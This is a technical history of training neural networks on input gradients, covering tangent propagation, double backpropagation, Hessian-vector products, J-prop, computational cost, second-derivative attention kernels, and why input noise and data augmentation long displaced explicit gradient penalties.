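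Tangent distance is used to classify images without a neural network. A program stores labelled images and gives a new image the label of the closest ones. To compare two images, it moves each one along its own tangent vectors and measures how close the two can get, instead of comparing them pixel by pixel. A tilted 9 can then match an upright 9 even if its pixels are closer to those of a tilted 4.

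Simard and colleagues tested tangent distance with seven tangent vectors, the six in the table and thickness. On 2,007 digits from US mail, it cut the error rate from 5.7% with ordinary distance to 2.5%, the same rate as two members of their group who read the digits themselves. A simple neural network had an error rate of 4.2%. On a larger collection with 60,000 training images, tangent distance cut the error rate from 2.4% to 1.1%, but a large neural network also reached 1.1%, and a combination of such networks reached 0.7%.

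These results are good evidence that tangent vectors capture how handwriting varies. They are weaker evidence for tangent propagation, because a network has to learn the invariance from its training examples, while tangent distance builds it into every comparison. The results on the larger collection also suggest that the benefit shrinks as data grows, because a flexible network can learn the invariances from enough examples. Simard and colleagues draw the same conclusion and compare both methods to having a much larger set of training images, which helps little when there are already plenty.

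They also warn that tangent propagation needs a network with enough capacity. Matching the derivatives is a strong extra constraint, and a network too small to match both them and the labels won't benefit.

### What the designer has to know

The invariance holds only near each training example. A function that changes as z², where z is the distance moved along the tangent vector, has a derivative of zero at the example, so the regularizer adds no penalty, but the function still rises by 1 between the example and z = 1.

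Local invariance is useful for digits. A 6 rotated by a few degrees is still a 6, but rotated by 180 degrees it becomes a 9, so a recognizer that ignored all rotations could not tell the two apart. Local invariance can also hold for larger changes than its name suggests. In one illustration from the 1998 chapter, tangent distance still recognized a 3 after a shift of five pixels, while ordinary distance confused it with an 8 or a 5 after a shift of more than two. A trained network may not generalize as far.

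A more serious limitation is that the designer has to know which changes are harmless. This is easy for printed or handwritten characters and harder for sound. Denker and colleagues suggest changes in pitch and timing for speech recognition. But Simard and colleagues wrote in 1998 that it is unclear which transformations leave speech unchanged, and that a program would have to learn the tangent vectors from data. Later researchers have taken tangent vectors from inside a trained model.

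Tangent propagation is sensitive to errors in the prior knowledge, a drawback noted in *Combining Inductive and Analytical Learning*, a set of course notes from Montana State University. Suppose the linear unit from earlier has a second example, at (2, 0), with target 3. This input is the first one moved by (1, −1), so the output should change along that direction. The weights (1.5, −0.5) fit both examples exactly. With μ = 0.1 and a desired derivative of zero at both examples, however, the best weights give outputs of about 1.44 and 2.56 instead of 1 and 3. More training would not help, because the regularizer conflicts with the labels. The course notes also describe a successor, the explanation-based neural network, which obtains its desired derivatives from previously trained networks and gives them more weight on examples that those networks predict well.

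### The post office and the patent

The US Postal Service paid for this work. Denker and colleagues describe a sorting machine in which a camera photographs a moving envelope, a network reads the zip code and a printer prints it on the envelope as a bar code. They say the neural networks of the time were about 95% accurate on handwritten digits that had not been cleaned up, and complain that training could take days or weeks. They also criticize weight decay for making a network less sensitive even to changes that turn one character into another. The same objection applies to double backpropagation.

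Their application claims priority from a US filing of 3 October 1991, two months before the NIPS conference. The US patent, *Training System for Neural Networks* (Denker, LeCun and colleagues, 1996), was granted on 5 November 1996 and belonged to Lucent Technologies. Its text fully describes how to train directional derivatives, but its only claim covers a recognition machine that uses tangent vectors to make additional images of known characters and adds them to its database, which is closer to data augmentation than to tangent propagation.

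The main differences between the two methods of 1991 and 1992 are these:

| | Double backpropagation | Tangent propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Direction penalized | Every direction in which the loss changes | Only the chosen tangent vectors |
| Use of the label | The penalty depends on the label and vanishes when the network fits it exactly | The penalty needs no label if the desired derivative is zero, so it can also use unlabelled images |
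| Knowledge required | None about the images, only a value for λ | Which changes are harmless, how to compute their tangent vectors, and a value for μ |

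## How much does it cost to train on a gradient?

According to most published timings, a gradient penalty makes each training step take roughly two to two and a half times as long. The slowdown isn't larger because double backpropagation and tangent propagation use second derivatives without needing to compute them one by one, and a network has an enormous number of them.

### A matrix that nobody has to build

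Let s be the input gradient of the loss, and let M be the matrix of mixed second derivatives, with one row per weight and one column per input. Each entry of M is the rate at which one entry of s changes as one weight changes. By the chain rule, the weight gradient of the penalty is

∇_w‖s‖² = 2Ms

The digit recognizer in *Tangent Prop* had 1,060 free parameters and 256 inputs, so its M would have 271,360 entries for each image. For a network with 25 million weights and 224-by-224-pixel colour images as input, M would have about 3.8 trillion entries and take up about 15 terabytes.

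Training only needs the product Ms, which has one entry per weight. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so M also describes how the weight gradient changes as the input changes. Ms is therefore the rate at which the ordinary weight gradient changes as the input moves along s:

Ms ≈ (∇_wL(x + δs) − ∇_wL(x)) / δ, for a small number δ

The right-hand side takes two ordinary gradient computations and no matrix. In the one-unit network from the explanation of double backpropagation, x is 1, s is 4, the ordinary weight gradients are 4 and 1, and the penalty's weight gradients are 192 and 48. With δ = 0.001, the input moves to 1.004 and the ordinary gradients become about 4.0967 and 1.0242. Dividing the changes by δ and doubling them gives 193.4 and 48.4, close to the exact 192 and 48.

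This kind of product is called a Hessian-vector product, after the Hessian, the square matrix of all the second derivatives of a function. M is the block of the Hessian that pairs weights with inputs.

### Pearlmutter's operator

The estimate above is inaccurate if δ is too large, because the gradient doesn't change in proportion to the step, or too small, because of rounding. Pearlmutter (1996), in *An Investigation of the Gradient Descent Process in Neural Networks*, points out that adding a tiny number to a large one loses precision, and so does subtracting two nearly identical gradients. In the example, δ = 0.00000001 would move the input from 1 to 1.00000004. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this back to 1, so the estimate would be zero.

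Pearlmutter had published an exact method in 1994. It takes the limit on paper, before any arithmetic, using an operator that gives the rate at which a quantity f changes as the weights w move along a vector v:

R{f(w)} = the derivative of f(w + δv) with respect to δ, at δ = 0

The operator obeys the usual rules for derivatives of sums, products and nested functions, and R{w} = v. One can therefore apply it to every line of backpropagation in turn. For example, the line y = W₂h becomes

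R{y} = V₂h + W₂R{h}

where V₂ is the part of v that belongs to W₂. Every variable in the program gains a companion that holds its rate of change. The companion of the weight gradient is exactly the Hessian times v. The time and memory this takes are proportional to the number of weights, while the size of the full Hessian is proportional to its square.

Pearlmutter credits Paul Werbos in 1988, Martin Møller in 1993 and researchers in automatic differentiation as early as 1985 with finding the same procedure independently. Werbos's version takes the gradient of a single number, the dot product of v with the weight gradient, by running a second backward pass through the first. Double backpropagation works this way too. Pearlmutter's version gives the same result by adding a forward pass and a backward pass of companions.

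Pearlmutter wanted Hessian-vector products to study and speed up ordinary training. He had used the finite-difference estimate for this in 1993 with LeCun and Simard at Bell Labs.

### J-prop, step by step

Flake and Pearlmutter moved the operator from the weights to the inputs in 1999. In their algorithm, J-prop, the weights stay fixed and the input moves along v, so R{x} = v. J-prop computes the exact weight gradient of either of two objectives, where J is the Jacobian and c is a desired value:

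- ½‖Jᵀu − c‖², which trains the gradient of a chosen combination u of the outputs
- ½‖Jv − c‖², which trains the directional derivative along a chosen v

Both derivations use an auxiliary function, the dot product of u with the network's outputs. Nobody minimizes this function. It is useful because its input gradient is Jᵀu. For the first objective, the steps are:

1. Run an ordinary forward pass on x.
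2. Run a backward pass that starts from u instead of the output errors, and continue it to the inputs, where it gives Jᵀu.
3. Set v = Jᵀu − c.
4. Run a forward pass for the companions, starting from R{x} = v.
5. Run a backward pass for the companions, starting from zero at the outputs because u is constant.

The companions of the weight gradients are now the result. For the second objective, the companions' forward pass must come before the ordinary backward pass because it supplies u = Jv − c. In each case, one of the two vectors depends on the weights, but the algorithm can treat it as a constant because the derivative of ½‖z‖² is z times the derivative of z, and the first z needs no further differentiation.

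The second objective with c = 0 is tangent propagation with a single tangent vector. Double backpropagation corresponds to the first objective with u set to the output error, but step 5 must change. The output error depends on the input, so for squared error the last pass must start from R{y} instead of zero. The table shows both versions for the one-unit network, where the output error is 1.

| Step | Formula | u = 1, held constant | u = output error |
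|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, h, y | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |
| 2 | b = W₂ᵀu | 2 | 2 |
| | d = g′(a) ⊙ b | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | v = W₁ᵀd | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | R{a} = W₁v | 4 | 4 |
| | R{h} = g′(a) ⊙ R{a} | 8 | 8 |
| | R{y} = W₂R{h} | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | R{u} | 0 | 16 |
| | R{b} = W₂ᵀR{u} | 0 | 32 |
| | R{d} = g′(a) ⊙ R{b} + g″(a) ⊙ R{a} ⊙ b | 16 | 80 |
| Result for W₁ | R{d}xᵀ + dvᵀ | 32 | 96 |
| Result for W₂ | R{u}hᵀ + uR{h}ᵀ | 8 | 24 |

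Doubling the results cancels the factor of ½ in the objective. The last column then gives 192 and 48, as before. The column with constant u gives 64 and 16, the weight gradients of a penalty on the output gradient. The starting value of one pass therefore determines whether the program penalizes the loss gradient or the output gradient.

Flake and Pearlmutter note that each companion pass takes almost exactly as long as the ordinary pass it copies, so J-prop needs four passes where ordinary training needs two. They used J-prop to train a network with ten tanh units on 100 values of the derivative of sin 3x + ½ sin 10x, and on no values of the function itself. After about 100 iterations, the network's derivative was very accurate but its output matched the function poorly, which is to be expected because a derivative determines a function only up to a constant.

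### Counting the multiplications

Etmann counts the operations more carefully. In most networks, the slowest steps are multiplications by a layer's weights, or by their transpose on the way back, so these are the steps in the count. For a network with L layers:

| What training minimizes | Operations | With L = 10 | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 2L − 1 | 19 | 1 |
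| Loss plus classical double backpropagation penalty | 4L − 1 | 39 | 2.1 |
| Loss plus most other penalties on one gradient | 5L − 2 | 48 | 2.5 |
| Loss plus the full Jacobian, with C = 10 outputs | 2L − 1 + C(3L − 1) | 309 | 16 |

Ordinary training takes L operations forward and L − 1 backward, because the backward pass can stop before it reaches the inputs. In double backpropagation, the backward pass continues to the inputs and takes L operations. Differentiating the backward pass takes another L, and differentiating the forward pass takes L − 1. With other penalties, training cannot reuse the backward pass that computed the penalty, so Etmann adds L − 1 operations for the loss's weight gradient. A program can avoid these extra operations by differentiating the sum of the loss and the penalty. The derivatives from both then pass back through the original network together, because each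 backward step is linear.

A Jacobian penalty repeats most of this work for every output. With 1,000 classes, the total for ten layers would be 29,019 operations, about 1,500 times as many as in ordinary training. Varga and colleagues' random sum of the outputs is appealing because it takes no more computation than any other penalty on a single gradient.

Gradient penalties take fewer operations in networks that use ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its second derivative is therefore zero wherever it exists. Etmann shows that a penalty on the gradient of a logit then doesn't need the last of the four passes, which reduces the total from 48 operations to 39. For the full Jacobian, the ten final passes merge into one, which reduces the operations for the penalty alone from 300 to 219.

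The counts leave out the products that form the weight gradients, such as dxᵀ. On a batch of images, each of these takes about as much work as a forward multiplication. Ordinary training needs L of them and double backpropagation needs 2L. For ten layers, including them raises the totals to 29 and 59, so the ratio is still about 2.

### Why memory grows too

During ordinary training, the software stores each layer's values in the forward pass because the backward pass needs them. In the backward pass, it can discard each layer's rates as soon as it has used them. With a gradient penalty, the backward pass is part of the function being differentiated, so the software has to keep those rates too. It needs them because the formulas derived earlier for the penalty's weight gradients contain e, b and d.

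Storage therefore roughly doubles. Flake and Pearlmutter's J-prop, for example, allocates one extra variable for every variable in the original program. If the original training run already filled the processor's memory, the designer has to use smaller batches or discard some values and recompute them later, which takes extra time. A full Jacobian penalty needn't take more memory than a single gradient penalty. Etmann's algorithm for ReLU networks processes the outputs one at a time and keeps only running sums.

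### Measured times

Ross and Doshi-Velez found that training on the gradient slightly more than doubled the time per batch for small convolutional networks that classify digits and letters. This agrees well with Etmann's count. Adversarial training took closer to three times as long as ordinary training, even with a one-step attack.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, timed a much larger network. They used Swin-B, a vision transformer, on eight V100 graphics processors (GPUs), and averaged three runs:

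| Training method | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.749 | 1 |
| With a gradient penalty | 5 | 1.848 | 2.47 |
| Adversarial, three-step attack | 8 | 2.943 | 3.93 |

Each attack step takes a forward and a backward pass, so three steps and the final update take eight passes. A one-step attack would take four passes, less computation than the penalty, and a seven-step attack would take sixteen. Whether a gradient penalty takes less computation than adversarial training therefore depends on how strong the attack is.

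The ratio of 2.47 is higher than the 2.1 that Etmann's count predicts. Transformers may account for part of the difference. They multiply parts of the input's representation by each other as well as by weights, and these operations require more computation when differentiated twice.

Total training time also depends on the number of steps. Ross and Doshi-Velez's training curves suggest that networks with a gradient penalty may need more steps to converge. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues shortened a full run from about three weeks to one by starting from a network already trained in the ordinary way.

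### Finite differences along the gradient

*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, by Finlay and Oberman, replaces the second derivative with a difference between two values of the loss. If the input moves along the input gradient, the loss rises at a rate equal to the gradient's length. One can therefore estimate that length by taking a short step in this direction:

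```
s = gradient of loss(x) with respect to x
d = s / length(s)              # from here on, a constant
rise = (loss(x + step*d) - loss(x)) / step
update the weights on loss(x) + (λ/2) * rise²
```

If s is zero, d is zero too. Finlay and Oberman set the step to 0.01. Treating d as a constant is the same shortcut as in J-prop, and the weight gradient approaches the correct value as the step shrinks. The software never differentiates a backward pass, so it can discard the first backward pass as soon as it has d.

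By Etmann's count, this scheme takes more multiplications than double backpropagation. A network with L layers needs L multiplications forward, L back to the input, L forward from the shifted input, and 2(L − 1) to differentiate the two loss values. For ten layers, that makes 48, against 39 for double backpropagation. Finlay and Oberman still found the scheme about 10% faster on small networks for handwritten digits and roughly 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The speedup must come from something the count leaves out, perhaps the lower memory use or the better-tuned software for ordinary backward passes.

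On CIFAR-10, their training runs took about 5.2 hours with the penalty, 2.1 hours without it, and 10.8 to 12.1 hours with adversarial training against a seven-step attack. The penalty slowed training by a factor of 2.5, which matches the ratio of 48 to 19. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the penalty increased training time from 20.3 hours to between 32.6 and 33.9, or by 61% to 67%. This is somewhat more than the 50% they mention in their introduction.

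A step of finite length also changes what the penalty measures. Suppose the steep linear unit from earlier, with weights (200, −199) and input (1, 1), misses its target by 0.001. The squared input gradient is only about 0.08, because the residual is small. But a step of 0.01 along the gradient raises the loss by almost 4, so the estimated rate is about 398 and its square is about 159,000. When the fit is nearly perfect, the finite-difference penalty can therefore be large for a steep function even though the double backpropagation penalty is small. Finlay and Oberman regard this error in the estimate as an advantage, because a robust network needs both a small gradient and a loss that stays nearly linear around each image.

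The scheme needs enough numerical precision to represent small changes in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a step with a total length of 0.01 changes a typical value by about 0.0002. Ordinary 32-bit numbers can easily represent this change. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in current training, neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.004 apart, so the shifted pixel would round back to its old value.

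### Forward mode for a single direction

Tangent propagation obtains its directional derivatives on the way forward, without a backward pass. This is called forward-mode differentiation, and software libraries offer it as a Jacobian-vector product, or jvp:

```
y, rate = jvp(network, x, v)
update the weights on loss(y, t) + μ * sum(rate²)
```

One ordinary backward pass through this calculation then gives all the weight gradients. That pass still involves g″, but the software doesn't have to run a backward pass through another backward pass.

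Using Etmann's method of counting, training with one tangent vector takes 4L − 2 operations, or 38 for ten layers, almost the same as double backpropagation. Each additional tangent vector adds 2L − 1, or 19. Using all seven of Simard and colleagues' tangent vectors would take 152 operations, eight times as many as ordinary training, which is a good reason to use only one per update.

Forward mode can also approximate double backpropagation. If each entry of v is +1 or −1 at random, the squared directional derivative of the loss along v equals, on average, the squared norm of the input gradient, ‖s‖², but a single estimate is noisy.

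### Attention and the second backward pass

For large transformers, the main difficulty has been software support. Transformers rely on attention, which compares every token, such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image, with every other token, so N tokens produce an N-by-N table of scores. Fast GPU programs for attention, called kernels, avoid storing this table. FlashAttention, the best-known family, computes it in small tiles and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them.

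Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) note in *FlashBoB* that FlashAttention supports the forward pass and the first backward pass, but not differentiating the backward pass. In the forum post *RuntimeError*, a PyTorch user trying to compute second derivatives of a GPT model reports the resulting error, that the derivative of the flash-attention backward pass "is not implemented".

PyTorch can differentiate plain attention twice, but plain attention stores the full tables of attention scores. In Givans and colleagues' test, a single attention layer the size of those in GPT-2 Small ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens on an 80-gigabyte GPU. With a batch of four sequences and 12 attention heads, one table at that length has 3.2 billion entries, and differentiating twice requires several such tables.

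The FlashBoB kernel computes the exact second derivatives in tiles. Differentiating the softmax twice requires two sums over each row of the table. Both sums enter the later formulas only through simple corrections, so FlashBoB applies these at the end of each row. It needs only two sweeps over the data, instead of the four it would seem to need if every later step had to wait for the sums. It handled 262,144 tokens on the same GPU. On complete training steps with second derivatives, it was 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as the fastest exact alternative that fitted in memory.

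Givans and colleagues' formulas also show why training on a gradient increases computation more for attention than for an ordinary layer. Attention's forward pass contains two large matrix products, and its first backward pass contains four. Differentiating that backward pass adds ten, and the final pass through the original operation adds another four. The total rises from 6 to 20, a factor of 3.3, while for an ordinary layer it doubles. This is consistent with the ratio of 2.47 for Swin-B, which mixes the two kinds of layer.

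Forward mode has the same limitation. *Channel Match* (2026), a paper on generating three-dimensional shapes, reports that standard FlashAttention provides no directional derivatives, while a plain implementation stores the whole table. Researchers who train image generators to work in very few steps need these derivatives, so several groups have written their own kernels. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) gives the formulas, which add four large matrix products to the two in ordinary attention. This fits the estimate in *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) that attention with directional derivatives typically takes about three times as much computation as the standard forward pass. That paper's kernels also include a backward pass through the directional derivatives, which tangent propagation would need. Morehead, in *jvp flash attention*, offers an open-source kernel that supports second-order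 derivatives.

Training on many GPUs can cause further trouble. Large models often use fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which splits the weights among the GPUs. *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency* (2025) found that PyTorch's jvp function did not work with FSDP, so it rewrote every layer to accept and return directional derivatives. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) found it simpler to wrap only the largest blocks of the network in jvp, then wrap the result in the distributed-training code. Applying jvp to a model that is already distributed fails because jvp would then have to differentiate the code that synchronizes gradients between GPUs.

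These problems matter much less for image classifiers. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16 patches has only 196 tokens, so its table has fewer than 40,000 scores per head. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* used PyTorch's plain attention, which already supports jvp, and found it sufficient for generating images.

Penalizing the derivative with respect to an internal layer instead of the input can also reduce computation, because only the layers above that one need to be differentiated twice. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026) uses penalties of this kind on language models with up to 32 billion parameters. Some variants in the paper change the internal values by a finite amount and compare the outputs, which requires no second derivatives.

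## Why were both methods little used for so long?

Between 1992 and the early 2010s, most researchers who wanted a smoother or more invariant network instead added noise to the inputs or trained on distorted copies of the images. The researchers who invented tangent propagation did the same.

### How far the neglect went

Researchers kept reinventing the same penalties. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) proposed penalizing the squared gradients of a network's outputs during training, a close relative of double backpropagation. The paper's eight references include neither Drucker and Le Cun's work nor *Tangent Prop*. In *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) tested a similar penalty on handwritten digits. Their introduction discusses Bishop's theory but not double backpropagation.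 Varga and colleagues list four papers from 2017 whose authors independently rediscovered some variant of the idea, and say they did too.

LeCun had co-written the original papers on both methods. In 1998, he and three co-authors reviewed their work on reading documents and compared many kinds of digit classifier. The comparison included tangent distance, but no network trained with double backpropagation or tangent propagation. The review cited 121 works, but none of the original papers on either method.

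Some specialists knew about the methods. Flake and Pearlmutter designed J-prop in 1999 to generalize both, and Todd Leen of the Oregon Graduate Institute analyzed tangent propagation mathematically. But these papers studied the methods rather than relying on them in working systems, so citations overstate how much people used them. The neglect was also specific to neural networks. Statisticians had long penalized derivatives when fitting smooth curves called splines, as Varga and colleagues point out.

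### Noise as a cheaper substitute

In *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (1992), Reed, Marks and Oh already described input noise as "a commonly used heuristic" for improving performance on new data. Noise needs no derivatives beyond those of ordinary training, yet it has nearly the same effect as a gradient penalty.

To see why, take a network with one output f(x), target t, error e = f(x) − t and loss ½e². Add noise ξ to the input, where each entry of ξ is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance σ². If the noise is small,

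f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f·ξ + ½ξᵀHξ

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and H is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. Put this into the loss and average over the noise. Each entry of ξ averages to zero, its square averages to σ², and the product of two different entries averages to zero. To second order, the result is

average noisy loss ≈ ½e² + ½σ²‖∇f‖² + ½σ²e × (the sum of H's diagonal entries)

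The middle term is a gradient penalty. The last term is awkward because it can be negative, so a program that minimized this formula directly could lower the loss by making the function curve sharply. (Bishop's version of the formula has ¼ in place of the last ½, apparently a slip, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.)

Bishop showed that the last term is negligible near the minimum. The function that minimizes the squared error gives the average target for each input, so its errors average to zero at every input even if individual errors are large. Noise moves this minimum only by an amount proportional to σ², so the average error there is also proportional to σ². This makes the last term proportional to σ⁴ and leaves ½σ²‖∇f‖². The argument requires plenty of data and a network flexible enough to come close to the best function.

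Training with input noise penalizes the gradient of the output, not the gradient of the loss. The linear unit with weights (2, −1), input (1, 1) and target 1 fits its example exactly, so its double backpropagation penalty is zero. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, its average loss is ½ × 0.01 × 5 = 0.025, which training can reduce by making the output less sensitive to the input. The squared gradient of the loss does not appear in the formula because noise is as likely to push the input towards higher loss as towards lower loss, and the two effects cancel.

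For cross-entropy, Bishop found a penalty equal to ½σ² times the squared gradient of the predicted probability p, divided by p(1 − p). This penalty also shrinks as a classifier becomes confident, but much more slowly than double backpropagation's. In the earlier one-input classifier, raising the steepness from 1 to 10 shrinks Bishop's penalty by a factor of about 43, compared with 350,000 for double backpropagation's.

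Reed and colleagues note the drawback that training has to present many more samples to average out the noise. Suppose the linear unit's target is 0, so that its error is 1. Noise of standard deviation 0.1 still adds 0.025 to the loss on average, but it typically changes the loss on a single copy by about 0.22, in either direction. Estimating the penalty to within 10% would therefore take roughly 8,000 copies. Training doesn't need such precision at every step, because the noise also averages out over many small updates.

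The equivalence gave people who already used noise little reason to switch to an explicit penalty. Bishop, however, recommended the penalty as a practical alternative to noise, and argued in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995) that adding a regularization term should be the method of choice for most practical applications.

Rifai and colleagues later compared the penalty and noise directly. They trained networks with tanh hidden units on three digit datasets: MNIST (10,000 test images), a black-and-white version of MNIST, and 9,298 images from the US Postal Service (USPS). The penalty was the sum of the squared entries of the outputs' Jacobian, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the test error rates.

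| Training method | MNIST | Black-and-white MNIST | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.82% | 2.01% | 5.74% |
| Weight decay | 1.66% | 2.20% | 5.6% |
| Input noise | 1.33% | 1.7% | 4.85% |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.31% | 1.65% | 4.85% |
| Noise and Jacobian penalty | 1.19% | 1.51% | 4.6% |

The results with the penalty and with noise differ by two test images out of 10,000 on MNIST and are tied on USPS. This is strong evidence that noise was an adequate substitute, at least for penalties on the output's gradient. The comparison doesn't include double backpropagation.

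Combining the two gave the lowest error on all three collections. Rifai and colleagues argue that this is because computing the Jacobian at a noisy input also penalizes the function's second derivatives, so the function stays flat further from each training example. On MNIST, the combination misclassified only 12 fewer images than the penalty alone, too small a difference to be sure of from one test set, though it also had lower error on the other two collections.

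### Distorted copies of the training images

Random noise treats all directions alike, so it is a substitute for a general gradient penalty. Data augmentation with shifted, rotated or stretched copies of the training examples is a substitute for tangent propagation. In *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, Leen worked out how closely augmentation and tangent propagation correspond.

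In the earlier calculation, a copy at a distance ε along the tangent vector had the same effect as tangent propagation with μ = ½ε². For random distortions with mean zero and variance σ², μ = ½σ². Leen's squared error has no factor of ½, so the coefficient there is the variance. With several independent distortions, each adds its own penalty. Bishop's result is the special case in which the distortion is a random movement in every input direction.

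As with noise, there is an extra term, which measures the correlation between errors in fitting the targets and changes in the output under distortion. This term is exactly zero if the network is already invariant or gives the average target for every input. For small distortions, it becomes negligible near the minimum if the network is flexible enough.

Leen also stresses that the correspondence holds only for small distortions and concerns only the best weights, not how quickly training finds them. It is therefore compatible with the earlier finding by Simard and colleagues that tangent propagation needed far fewer forward propagations than training on distorted copies.

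In practice, people used distortions too large for Leen's approximation, and the larger size probably helped. In 1998, LeCun's group trained LeNet-5 on MNIST's 60,000 training images plus 540,000 copies that were randomly shifted, resized, squeezed and slanted, much like the changes behind the tangent vectors of 1991. LeNet-5 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image and so already handles shifts fairly well, but adding the distorted copies still cut the test error from 0.95% to 0.8%.

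The group kept the total number of image presentations the same when it added the extra images, so the network processed each image only about twice instead of 20 times. The improvement therefore took no extra training computation, apart from making the copies. Training LeNet-5 took two to three days on one processor, and tangent propagation with even a single tangent vector would have roughly doubled that. Training time alone doesn't explain the choice, though, because the group also argued that training time matters little to a recognizer's eventual users, who would accept much longer training for slightly better accuracy.

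In 2003, after moving to Microsoft, Simard went further. With Steinkraus and Platt, he introduced elastic distortions in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. These distortions imitate the small uncontrolled movements of a writer's hand. The program draws a random displacement for every pixel, smooths the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together, and scales them to the desired strength. With the settings that worked best on MNIST, the typical displacement is a little over one pixel. Because pen strokes are thin, a tangent vector describes a change of this size only roughly.

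| Network | No distortion | Shifts, rotations and slants | Elastic distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 800 hidden units | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Convolutional | not reported | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The 0.4% error rate was the lowest that Simard and colleagues knew of on MNIST. Elastic distortions removed more than half the fully connected network's errors, while the Jacobian penalty in the 2011 comparison removed just over a quarter. The two results come from different networks, so comparing them is only a rough guide, but it suggests that using knowledge of how handwriting varies reduced errors more than a general preference for smooth functions did.

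Simard and colleagues put the size of the training set first among their recommended practices. They also list tangent propagation, along with weight decay and several other techniques, as a complex method that their network did not need. They tried most of the other techniques and found no benefit, but they do not report trying tangent propagation. Their results therefore show that a network could do very well without tangent propagation, but do not show whether adding it would have helped.

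They suggest that some specialized techniques arose from limits on computing speed that no longer applied. Computers had become about 30 times as fast in eight years, which made hundreds of passes through the training set practical. If so, faster hardware weakened the case for tangent propagation, whose main advertised benefit was learning an invariance in fewer steps. Distortions were also easier to design. Simard and colleagues observe that a plausible distortion is simple to produce, while the corresponding invariance can be arbitrarily complicated, so it is better to let the network learn the invariance from distorted copies.

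### Programming the derivatives by hand

Before automatic differentiation became common, anyone who wanted to train a network on its input gradients had to derive and program the extra formulas. Varga and colleagues, writing 26 years later, attribute the small scale of the original experiments to this and to slow hardware, but the researchers of the 1990s did not report these reasons themselves.

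Even ordinary networks were hard to program. In 2003, Simard and colleagues wrote that convolutional networks were unpopular among engineers because they were difficult to implement. Their software consisted of modules, each with hand-written functions to compute its outputs and the gradients for its inputs and weights. To check these functions, they changed each input and weight by a tiny amount and compared the resulting change in output with the programmed derivative. They considered this test important because a network may still learn reasonably well with wrong derivatives, so the mistakes can go unnoticed.

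A gradient penalty would have required another set of functions for every type of module, to differentiate the backward pass, and another set of tests. Rifai and colleagues still wrote out their Jacobian by hand in 2011. For a network with one tanh hidden layer and logistic outputs, the derivative of output i with respect to input j is

fᵢ(1 − fᵢ) × the sum over hidden units l of W₂[i,l] × W₁[l,j] × (1 − hₗ²)

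where fᵢ is the output and hₗ the value of hidden unit l. This is manageable for one hidden layer, but each further layer adds another sum inside the formula, and training then needs the derivative of the whole expression with respect to every weight.

These difficulties made the methods unattractive but not impossible to use. Bishop had published an extended form of backpropagation for such derivatives in 1993, and J-prop provided a general method in 1999. The finite-difference version of tangent propagation in the Bell Labs patent needed only ordinary backpropagation, so people could have used it at any time. Its neglect suggests that programming was not the main obstacle.

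The burst of rediscoveries in 2017 fits the software explanation better. By then, Varga and colleagues could add double backpropagation to a network with one TensorFlow statement. But computers were also much faster, and adversarial examples had given researchers a new reason to care about input gradients, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much the software contributed.

### The contractive autoencoder

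The most successful gradient penalty of this period was used in autoencoders, which are networks that learn without labels. The encoder turns the input into a list of hidden values, called a representation, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the input from it. Researchers used the trained encoder as the starting point for a classifier, a procedure called pretraining.

In the contractive autoencoder, which Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, training minimizes

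reconstruction error + λ‖J‖²

Here J is the Jacobian of the encoder's hidden values with respect to the input, and ‖J‖² is the sum of its squared entries (the squared Frobenius norm). The penalty alone would favour an encoder that ignores its input, but the decoder could not then reconstruct that input. The encoder therefore has to stay sensitive to the ways the training examples differ, but can become insensitive to everything else.

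The penalty is also easy to compute. For an encoder with a single layer of logistic units, which give values h between 0 and 1, the slope of each unit is h(1 − h), so

‖J‖² = the sum over hidden units of [h(1 − h)]² × (the sum of the unit's squared incoming weights)

If a unit's squared weights sum to 5, it contributes about 0.31 to the penalty when h is 0.5, but only about 0.0005 when h is 0.99. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights, as weight decay does, or by moving units towards the flat ends of their range. The formula contains no backward pass, so the program can differentiate it like any other part of the loss. Using it avoids most of the programming work and computation that made gradient penalties unattractive in deeper networks.

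The main rival was the denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct a clean input from a corrupted copy, so the comparison was again between a penalty and noise. *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (Rifai, Muller and colleagues, 2011) reports that the contractive autoencoder equalled or beat denoising and other regularized autoencoders on a range of datasets. Rifai and colleagues then used the learned features to initialize classifiers, which achieved the lowest error rates of the time on several datasets and beat other methods of pretraining. A gradient penalty could therefore do better than noise, at least where it took little computation.

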